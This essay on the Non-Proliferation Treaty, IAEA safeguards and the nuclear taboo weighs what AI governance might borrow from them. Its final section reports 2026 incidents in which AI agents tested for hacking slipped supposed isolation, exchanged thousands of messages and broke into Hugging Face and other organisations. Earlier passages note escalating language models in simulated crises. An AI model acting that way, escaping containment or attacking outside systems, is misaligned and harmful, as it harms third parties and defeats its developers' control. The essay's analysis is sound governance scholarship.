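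Researchers have had trouble preserving the limits they won on military work. Google's employees pressured the company into leaving a Pentagon contract in 2018, but in February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. A year later, several hundred Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Within days, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar limits.

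Some scientists have become decision-makers by founding companies. Dario Amodei, who trained as a physicist, could commit Anthropic to outside evaluators in September 2026 on his own authority. He could not slow the rest of the industry, and Anthropic's need to compete gives him reasons to keep developing AI that Truman's advisers did not have.

Adler's account also depends on ideas spreading between countries. Since 2023, Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, have met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, much as scientists met at the Pugwash conferences during the Cold War. They have agreed on "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying themselves without human approval. They do not represent their whole field, since other leading researchers, such as Yann LeCun, consider the extinction risk far-fetched.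 Nobody has yet shown that these meetings changed either government's position.

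## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA

Both American plans of 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority, but it was never created. The IAEA, founded in 1957, instead inspects nuclear facilities that belong to states and companies. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report had concluded that a similar arrangement could not provide security. Since 1970, most of the agency's inspection work has come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" often also want rules like some of those in the treaty, because inspectors need rules to check against.

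### The bargain

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute some of their uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would supply it for electricity, medicine and farming. The IAEA grew out of this proposal, but its stockpile never became significant. Inspection mattered more, because countries that sold reactors wanted to know that buyers weren't making bombs with them. According to a textbook excerpted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, the early safeguards covered only the plants and materials named in a particular agreement. A country could therefore accept inspectors at one reactor and build another without them.

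The Non-Proliferation Treaty closed that gap for its members. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members able to help them with it agree to do so. The nuclear-weapon states promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons, and to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline for disarmament and provides for no inspections of it.

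The bargain's third benefit, which the treaty's text hardly mentions, was that a state that gave up the bomb gained some assurance that its neighbours had done the same. For countries that didn't much want nuclear weapons, this was probably worth more than help with reactors.

Washington and Moscow drafted most of the treaty together. According to one study in Hatz's review, this became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop further spread. They also shared particular fears, above all of a West German bomb. On this reading, the treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because it required neither superpower to give up anything it had.

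### Significant quantities

Safeguards are meant to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount at which the IAEA can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Both figures allow for material lost in manufacture, but a skilled designer needs less, and even the Nagasaki bomb contained less than 8 kilograms of plutonium.

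Inspectors also have to detect a diversion in time. For separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a state could turn into a bomb within weeks, the goal is to detect it within about a month. For low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment, the goal is a year.

Inspectors can count fuel rods, seal them and monitor them with cameras, but liquids and powders are much harder to check. If a plant extracts 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel, roughly the design capacity of Japan's plant at Rokkasho, and the inspectors' annual balance has a standard error of 1%, that error is 80 kilograms. To limit false alarms to one year in twenty, inspectors must ignore any shortfall below 1.65 standard errors, or 132 kilograms. A theft must be twice that large, about 264 kilograms or 33 significant quantities, to have a 95% chance of exceeding the threshold. Inspectors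 therefore draw up balances more often and rely heavily on cameras and instruments inside the plant.

### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. Inspectors visited its declared research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had spent years and a great deal of money on a secret enrichment programme, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that they hadn't entered. One of its methods was electromagnetic separation, which the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge and most experts considered obsolete. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to extract enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel and make it into a bomb between inspections.

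The consultants of 1946 had warned that inspectors would not look for a kind of factory they didn't expect. The safeguards of 1990 checked whether a state's declarations were correct, but hardly tested whether they were complete. In 1997, the IAEA adopted an Additional Protocol to fix this. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and must let inspectors into undeclared places at short notice. Inspectors also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust, because a few particles can reveal undeclared enrichment. About 140 states now apply the protocol, but it remains voluntary.

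In North Korea, IAEA inspectors caught a false declaration. The government said in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium in a sample shows when someone last purified it. The inspectors' samples pointed to several separations over several years. When the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty.

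Members can withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect, after talks with the United States. In January 2003 it announced that it would complete the withdrawal after the one remaining day of notice. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The inspectors had done their job more than ten years earlier, but neither the United States nor the Security Council found a way to act on their findings.

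### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations. There are nine today: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Six states had the bomb when the treaty took effect in 1970, counting Israel, which has never confirmed having it. Four more have built one since, including South Africa, which later gave up its weapons.

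This is an impressive record, but Kennedy's forecast is a poor measure of what the treaty achieved. BlueDot Impact's excerpts include an earlier version, from the 1960 election campaign, in which he expected 10, 15 or 20 nations to have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. Only five had tested a bomb by then, and the treaty didn't yet exist. The forecasts treated the ability to build a bomb as a sign that a state would build one. By most counts about thirty states have at least explored the idea, and their reasons for stopping vary:

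| State | What happened | What probably decided it | What the treaty or the IAEA contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Dropped its bomb research in the 1960s | Cost, domestic opposition and doubts about military value | Made the choice formal |
| South Korea | Gave up buying a French plutonium plant in 1976 | American pressure on an ally | A rule for Washington to cite |
| South Africa | Dismantled six bombs around 1990 | Fewer threats abroad and the approaching end of apartheid | Inspectors confirmed the dismantling |
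| Iraq | Lost its secret programme after 1991 | Defeat in war | Missed the programme, then helped to destroy it |
| Libya | Gave up a secret programme in 2003 | Sanctions, and the interception of centrifuge parts | Inspectors checked the dismantling |
| North Korea | Left and tested a bomb | Nothing stopped it | Exposed the false declaration |

In most of these cases the treaty wasn't the main cause of restraint, though it often made restraint easier to prove. South Africa had already dismantled its weapons when it joined in 1991, and joining gave it a way to convince others that it had. Alliances probably did more to restrain the richest potential nuclear states, such as West Germany and Japan, which had the industry to build a bomb but also had American protection.

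Comparing members with non-members doesn't settle the question either, because states that never wanted a bomb had little reason to stay out. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 by estimating how inclined each state was to join treaties in general. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Only around twenty states have seriously tried to build a bomb, so the estimate rests on few cases, but it is better evidence than Kennedy's failed forecast. The treaty probably helped, mainly with undecided states, though its effect is hard to separate from that of American power.

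### Maas's argument from norms

Maas built the first lesson of his 2019 article on this record. He took three ideas that scholars had used to explain nuclear history and asked whether each might also apply to military AI. The first was that institutionalising a norm can slow or counter the spread of weapons. A norm is institutionalised when it is part of treaties, agencies and official routine, so that a government has to justify breaking it.

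Maas drew on the political scientist Scott Sagan's three explanations for why states build nuclear weapons: they feel threatened, powerful domestic groups want the weapons, or they see them as a mark of status. Norms affect the last of these. Sagan contrasted France, which tested a bomb in 1960 when having one seemed part of being a great power, with Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, when keeping them would have associated it with pariah states. Norms may have influenced both decisions, but Ukraine also needed Western money, and Moscow controlled the launch codes.

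In 2024, McNamara credited the treaty with stigmatising nuclear weapons and hoped that a global framework could similarly discourage dangerous AI practices. But stigma works best when others can see who is breaking the norm. A country that tests a nuclear weapon cannot hide for long that it has one, whereas an army can change how much a drone decides for itself through a software update, which is harder to detect.

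Maas accepted that there were "key differences" between the two technologies. Hatz cites him on two of them, that AI is a general-purpose technology and that it is hard to verify what AI systems do. She lists him among researchers who therefore look to norms, openness and expert networks where formal inspection won't work. That makes the first lesson more useful for AI but also less certain, since the nuclear norm was backed by inspections.

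In arms control, confidence-building measures aim to reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that it may be too early for AI arms control and recommends these measures in the meantime.

### Accidents in permitted hands

The treaty governs which states may have nuclear weapons but does little to make those states' weapons safe. Maas's third lesson, about "normal accidents", concerns this safety problem and led him to call promises of "meaningful human control" over military AI largely inadequate.

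The conference paper behind this lesson describes the American Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Maas explains that people were nominally in control but habitually approved the system's recommendations. He also argues that opaque systems make it harder to learn from near misses, because operators may not know what one looks like. Competing aims make this worse. For example, a developer with a deadline may prefer not to report a small anomaly or let rivals learn from it.

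Nuclear history partly supports the lesson and partly counts against it. In 1979 a training tape made American computers show a massive Soviet attack, in 1980 a faulty chip did much the same, and in 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that didn't exist. Each time, people recognised the false alarm. The accidents were "normal" in Perrow's sense, but human supervision worked because the officers had several minutes and, in the American cases, separate radars to check. Such supervision depends on time and independent evidence, and a promise that a person will approve each strike doesn't guarantee either.

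Some newer evidence concerns AI as an adviser. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear options. A 2025 study of twelve newer models found similar behaviour, and better reasoning did not remove it. Simulations are weak evidence of how an army would use such a system, since staff officers would see the advice first. But those officers could come to trust the advice, as the Patriot crews trusted their system.

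### One institution or several

Maas returned to the question of institutions in 2020, when he, Peter Cihon and Luke Kemp studied whether AI needs one central body. They did not use the IAEA as a case, so it is a useful further test of their conclusions.

Cihon and colleagues found that a central body has more power and is cheaper to take part in. The World Trade Organization, for instance, is powerful enough that environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with it. Poor countries and campaign groups can't afford to attend many separate forums, which weakens the claim that such arrangements are more legitimate. Rules made by separate bodies can also conflict. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged replacement chemicals that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. Supporters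 of governance by many bodies argue that it lets people try different policies and can be more legitimate than rule from one centre.

They also warned that central bodies are slow to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. They expected AI to be especially difficult, because talks go badly when a few states have much larger stakes and much better information than the rest. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a counterexample, since the superpowers had those advantages and negotiators still finished it within a few years because the two agreed with each other.

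The breadth-or-depth dilemma fits the nuclear case better. Strict rules discourage states from joining, so treaties with wide membership usually have weak rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty got nearly every state to join and still imposed strict rules on most of them, but only by leaving its most powerful members almost unconstrained. India, Pakistan and Israel refused to join.

Cihon and colleagues worried most about brittleness. A central body may be unable to adapt to a problem its founders didn't foresee, powerful interests may capture it, and a public failure could discredit later and better attempts. They concluded that locking in a badly designed institution could be worse than leaving governance split among several bodies. The IAEA's experience is mixed. It did adapt after Iraq's secret weapons programme was discovered, but this took six years. It also had to make the new inspections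 optional, because amending the treaty requires the agreement of every nuclear-weapon state and every member of the IAEA's board, which is almost impossible to get. The agency did resist capture in March 2003, when its director told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived Iraqi nuclear programme. The United States still invaded less than two weeks later.

AI governance has stayed scattered, as some early researchers expected. The United States blocked a Canadian and French proposal for an international AI panel at the G7 in 2019. The proposal became a smaller partnership in 2020, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, absorbed the partnership in 2024. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI, but neither can carry out inspections.

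### The current strain

The disarmament half of the bargain is in poor condition. The United States left the treaty banning medium-range missiles in 2019. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and withdrew its ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests, which the United States has never ratified. New START expired in February 2026. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document at their 2015 and 2022 review conferences.

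Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States that they would respect its borders. Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Any state considering restraint can see that the assurances failed, whether or not Ukraine could have used the warheads.

Iran's case shows that safeguards can track a country's nuclear material only while inspectors have access to it. In June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, containing about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors could make this estimate because the material was under safeguards. Israel and the United States, fearing what the stockpile meant, then bombed Iran's enrichment sites, and Iran restricted inspections. In November the IAEA reported that it had been unable to verify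 the stockpile for five months.

### What an AI agreement could borrow

Of the treaty's three main parts, the exchange of benefits for restraint has interested AI researchers the longest. Roberts's *AI for Peace* (2019) started from Eisenhower's speech and proposed AI norms that the United States could lead. Hatz describes a later proposal, "NPT+", that would limit who has advanced AI, set rules for its use and share its benefits. Its designers hoped it would need less intrusive monitoring.

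The civil nuclear help offered in this exchange can also help countries build weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Fuhrmann, who found that the treaty restrains its members, also found that civil nuclear help makes weapons programmes more likely. After India's test, supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules, which the European Leadership Network suggests as a parallel for AI exports. Giving countries access to an AI model over the internet would be safer than giving them chips or weights, because the supplier can withdraw it. But companies already sell such access to almost anyone who pays, so offering it gives countries little reason to join an agreement unless governments are prepared to refuse it to those that don't.

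The treaty's legal divide between states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 and all others was arbitrary but clear, and it would be much harder to copy for AI. In a passage in BlueDot Impact's readings, Paul Scharre quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who thought the strongest limits were simple and "qualitative and not a matter of degree". A nuclear explosion either happens or it doesn't, whereas AI capability increases gradually. Most states also gave up little by forgoing nuclear weapons, but few would agree to forgo advanced AI in general, because they want it for their economies. They would give up less by promising only not to build superintelligence, since hardly any could afford to try. Perry World House's contributors suggest an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Hatz notes the standing objection that all such clubs entrench a division between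 rich and poor countries, as critics say of the nuclear regime.

An inspectorate is the most promising part of the nuclear model for AI governance to borrow, provided that it counts something physical. An AI inspectorate could count chips much as the IAEA counts fuel rods, without the measurement errors that the IAEA faces at plutonium plants. However, it would have no equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material needed to make a bomb, because nobody knows how many chips a dangerous system needs and the number keeps falling.

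Inspecting the models themselves is much further off. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that AI has no comparable measurement that experts on both sides would accept, since methods for reading a model's inner workings are still immature. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026), written after American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May, also stresses that AI's capabilities are hard to measure. It would be useful for the two governments to develop a shared way of testing models, and they could begin before agreeing on any limits.

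## The nuclear taboo and norms of non-use

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The Non-Proliferation Treaty can't explain this, because the five states it allows to keep nuclear weapons haven't used them either. Many scholars credit a nuclear taboo, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong in itself. A belief like this might also restrain people who build or use dangerous AI, even where inspectors can't see what they are doing.

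### Four reasons not to use a bomb

Leaders may decide against using a nuclear weapon for several reasons, and the record of non-use looks the same whichever reason they have:

| Restraint | Why a leader holds back | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The enemy or its ally would strike back | An enemy that can't retaliate |
| Tradition of non-use | Breaking the habit would ruin the state's reputation | A benefit larger than that cost |
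| Taboo | Using the weapon is wrong | A change in moral beliefs |
| Legal ban | A treaty or court forbids it | Withdrawal, or an exception for self-defence |

Deterrence can't fully explain why states have refrained from using nuclear weapons, since nuclear powers have lost wars to enemies that had no bomb, including the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, called the deterrence explanation "either wrong or incomplete", though she allowed that luck had played a part. Her 2007 book, also called *The Nuclear Taboo*, examines four occasions when American leaders considered using the bomb: Japan in 1945, the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the 1991 Gulf War.

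The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers to call nuclear non-use a tradition rather than a taboo. According to The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use*, he thinks states deter themselves because the effects of a nuclear attack would be so terrible that the attacker's reputation would suffer. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, makes a stronger claim. She defines the taboo as a prohibition on using nuclear weapons first, and says it consists of a belief about non-use rather than non-use itself, so eighty years without a nuclear attack do not prove that a taboo exists. The two accounts differ on what happens when using a bomb would be advantageous. Someone who only fears the consequences will use it once the benefit is large enough, but someone who holds a taboo should be much harder to persuade.

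The law against using nuclear weapons is weaker than the norm. In 1996 the World Court advised that using them would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this applied to a state whose survival was at stake. A treaty banning the weapons entirely took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The taboo also does not stop states from owning nuclear weapons or openly preparing to use them.

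### How the stigma grew

The nuclear taboo took time to form after Hiroshima. Tannenwald reports that about 86% of Americans surveyed soon after the war approved of the bombings. Truman was more troubled by them than his reputation suggests. The day after Nagasaki he ordered a halt to further atomic attacks, telling his cabinet that killing another 100,000 people was too horrible to think about. He then kept the bombs out of military hands. In 1948 a UN commission classed atomic weapons with chemical and biological ones as "weapons of mass destruction".

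The stigma grew mostly in the 1950s. Fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in March 1954 contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom died that year. Scientists also found radioactive strontium in animal bones and milk. Protesters in North America, Western Europe and Japan demanded an end to the tests, and people came to see the bomb as more like poison than a very large explosive. The Soviet Union encouraged some of this opposition, since the United States relied more on nuclear weapons.

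The American government resisted the taboo. In October 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, told colleagues that "we must manage to remove the taboo" on using atomic weapons. Official policy that month treated them as being as available as other munitions, and Dulles spent years arguing that small nuclear weapons were ordinary ones. By 1957 he accepted that world opinion was not ready for this view. In 1958 Eisenhower remarked that the new thermonuclear weapons were less powerful than world opinion, and the United States suspended its nuclear tests that year.

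Dulles is good evidence that a taboo existed, because he didn't share it and wanted it gone. But it mattered to him because breaking it would damage his country's standing, which is how Paul explains restraint. He also complained before the largest protests began, so fallout must have strengthened an aversion that was already there. If AI followed the same course, campaigners would need to make revulsion common enough that leaders feared provoking it, but they would not need to convert the people who run AI companies or armies. They might succeed even against the wishes of the most powerful state.

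### What surveys found

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino tested whether Americans' dislike of nuclear weapons behaves like a taboo. The polling firm YouGov supplied five groups of about 150 people, according to Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms*. Participants read an invented news story about an al Qaeda nuclear site in Syria and said whether they would approve of destroying it with nuclear or conventional weapons. The nuclear strike had a 90% chance of success, and the conventional strike's chance varied between groups.

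When the nuclear and conventional strikes each had a 90% chance of success, only about a fifth of people preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%, about half did. That gap of about 30 percentage points is well above the roughly 11 points that could easily be luck in groups this small. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains that a taboo should not give way so easily to changes in costs and benefits. Even opponents of the nuclear strike mostly gave a practical reason, the fear of setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

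Sagan and Valentino published a harsher test in 2017, modelled on Truman's choice in 1945. In July 2015 they asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a war with Iran. The United States could invade and lose about 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city and kill 100,000 civilians. Sagan told a Harvard audience that 60% supported the bomb, according to The Harvard Crimson (2017). In another version the bomb killed two million people, or a hundred Iranian civilians for each American soldier instead of five, and almost 60% still approved. Most respondents seem to have cared mainly about American lives and winning the war, whereas the Syrian experiment might suggest that people weigh all the consequences.

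Ordinary polls had suggested that Americans were turning against the bomb. War on the Rocks compares what they said about the bombing of Japan in 1945 and 2015:

| What the United States should have done | 1945 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped both bombs, as it did | 53.5% | 28.5% |
| Quickly used many more before Japan could surrender | 22.7% | 2.9% |
| Demonstrated the bomb over an unpopulated area | 13.8% | 31.6% |
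| Used no atomic bombs | 4.5% | 14.4% |

People answering in 2015 were judging a war that could no longer harm them. The Iranian scenario put American soldiers at risk again, and much of the change in opinion disappeared. People also give stricter answers to questions about general rules. In a survey by the Human Security Lab at UMass Amherst, 83% said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a populated civilian area. If the same people had answered both this survey and the Iranian one, at least 43% would have had to approve of an attack they thought should always be illegal.

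These results make it hard to claim that most Americans hold a taboo in the strict sense. They are weaker evidence about presidents and generals, who have to live with the consequences of a decision and may feel more strongly than survey respondents. But a president who holds back from using nuclear weapons because he expects public outrage may be overestimating it.

More recent research has examined when the aversion weakens. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from CISAC, the Stanford centre where Sagan works, reports that attitudes can shift depending on the arguments people encounter in the press. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes online experiments since 2019 that used variations on the Iranian scenario. They found no general human attitude to nuclear weapons, as much depended on the context and the individual. The article warns against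 assuming that leaders would avoid nuclear weapons in a deep crisis.

### The taboo in early AI research

Early AI governance research seems to have made little use of the nuclear taboo. Most of the main studies cover nuclear history only up to a point before much of a taboo had formed. Maas came closer in 2019, arguing that institutionalised norms can slow the spread of military AI, but this mainly concerns who acquires a weapon rather than whether they use it.

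Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, wanted to stigmatise them, but usually looked to models other than the nuclear taboo. The Future of Life Institute's July 2015 open letter compared AI researchers with chemists and biologists, most of whom do not want to build chemical or biological weapons. In 2021 the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued that the campaign had followed the bans on landmines and blinding lasers too closely. Autonomy is harder to stigmatise than a particular object because it is a function that many kinds of weapon can have.

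The nuclear taboo was even less useful to people who wanted restraint in building very powerful AI, because it covers the use of weapons rather than their development. In December 2022 Grace published an essay arguing that societies had often held back from technologies they could have developed, such as human cloning. The rule against cloning people forbids making something, which is closer to what she had in mind for AI.

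### Testing the analogy

An argument from the nuclear taboo to AI would run roughly as follows:

1. After 1945, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons was wrong helped to stop governments from using them.
2. This belief took hold because nuclear use is a single visible act, because use was what people feared, and because Hiroshima had shown them what it meant.
3. Dangerous AI is similar in these respects.
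4. So a similar belief could restrain AI.

The claim that a taboo has helped prevent the use of nuclear weapons is probably true if the taboo includes leaders' fear of other people's revulsion. Whether AI is similar depends on exactly what people want to forbid.

Everyone can tell whether a state has used a nuclear weapon, but an army may use AI every day to sort photographs, plan supply routes and suggest targets, with no single moment when that use becomes unacceptable. The nuclear line is partly a human creation as well, though. The smallest American nuclear warhead had an explosive power of 10 to 20 tons of TNT, and the United States dropped a conventional bomb of about 11 tons on Afghanistan in 2017. Dulles was right that the two kinds of weapon overlapped, but people insisted on treating them differently.

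People might also draw a sharp line somewhere in AI. The best candidate so far is the decision to launch nuclear weapons, which President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 should stay under human control. This would be a clear rule about use, but Scharre and Lamberth point out that an adversary probably couldn't observe whether a state was following it.

Under the nuclear taboo, states can keep about 12,000 warheads because most people think a warhead in storage does little harm. People who fear that a superintelligent AI could escape its developers' control can't accept a similar arrangement. They think the danger starts when a company builds the system, so they need a norm against development. The ban on biological weapons is a closer model because it forbids states to develop or keep them, though the Soviet Union's programme shows that a state can break such a norm in secret.

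Scharre and Lamberth think nobody fully understood the horror of poison gas or nuclear weapons until armies had used them. AI may never provide a comparable demonstration, because its harms could build up through many small failures, or the first unmistakable disaster could be too large to recover from. Tannenwald's history makes this less discouraging, since Hiroshima alone did not create the nuclear taboo. Much of the stigma came from peacetime nuclear tests that injured bystanders and from scientists who explained the risk to the public. But people might have paid less attention to strontium from fallout in their milk if they had not already seen photographs of Hiroshima.

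### Horror and military value

Scharre and Lamberth think states weigh a weapon's horror against its military value, and that this is why states banned gas but kept nuclear weapons. Gas is still useful in battle, because even the threat of it slows an army down by forcing soldiers to wear masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. Most states nevertheless decided that this advantage did not justify the suffering and the risk that the enemy would use gas too.

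A weapon's horror, weighed against its military value, better explains whether states keep it than whether they use it. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s and the Syrian government used it against its own people, while nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. The chemical norm is stricter on paper, but states have followed the nuclear norm more consistently. Fear of retaliation probably accounts for some of the difference, since neither Iran nor the Syrian rebels could retaliate in kind.

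Whether a ban is workable matters too. Scharre and Lamberth list four conditions for this: a clear rule, armies that can obey it, a way to check that others do, and a small number of countries whose agreement is essential. Simple and complete bans tend to do best, partly because they help to stigmatise the weapon. Unlike "no gas", "no AI" is not such a rule, because people disagree about what counts as AI. A promise to keep AI out of war would resemble a nineteenth-century promise to fight without industry.

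States have sometimes banned a weapon before anyone used it widely. In 1995 they agreed not to use lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ban was easy to accept because it still allowed lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Medieval popes condemned the crossbow in 1139, but it was too useful to give up and was in common use by the end of the century.

Military AI currently looks more like the crossbow. Armies expect a lot from it, and Scharre and Lamberth worry that its reputation for superhuman precision may hide its dangers. The public's aversion may not be firm either. In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported survey experiments in which Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons if doing so would protect American troops. Sagan and Valentino found something similar for nuclear weapons.

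Restraint also tends to collapse when one side abandons it. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* cites a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that violations of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. A norm against a particular military use of AI would be especially fragile if each side could suspect the other of breaking it but couldn't check.

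### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, incidents involving AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, tested the idea of an AI stigma. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency, July 2026).

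Unlike most uses of AI, a break-in is a distinct act with a victim, which should make it easier to stigmatise. But it is much less visible than a nuclear explosion. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The earliest of Anthropic's cases took months to come to light.

OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026). On 3 September, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated at its highest level of cyber risk. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. After further incidents, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed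 Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026).

These pauses were costly and probably sincere, but they reflect prudence rather than a taboo, because the company decided when each one started and what would end it. No fixed limit has followed. The White House accord of 29 September doesn't ban any kind of system. President Trump promised that day never to "stifle" AI, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (Associated Press, September 2026).

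Three months is a short time for a stigma to form. Eight years passed between Hiroshima and Dulles's complaint about a taboo, and the American government opposed the taboo throughout. The break-ins may also be too bloodless to create a stigma, since the victims were organisations and the damage was to computers.

Another difficulty is that the nuclear taboo restrains a leader deciding whether to use a weapon, whereas OpenAI's staff never decided to attack Hugging Face. People would have to condemn an earlier decision, such as running hacking tests without secure barriers, much as they came to condemn drunk driving whether or not the driver hit anyone. Police can also test drivers against a fixed alcohol limit at the roadside. A rule that no agent under test for hacking may reach the internet would be almost as simple, but outsiders might learn that a company had violated it only after an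 agent had broken in somewhere.
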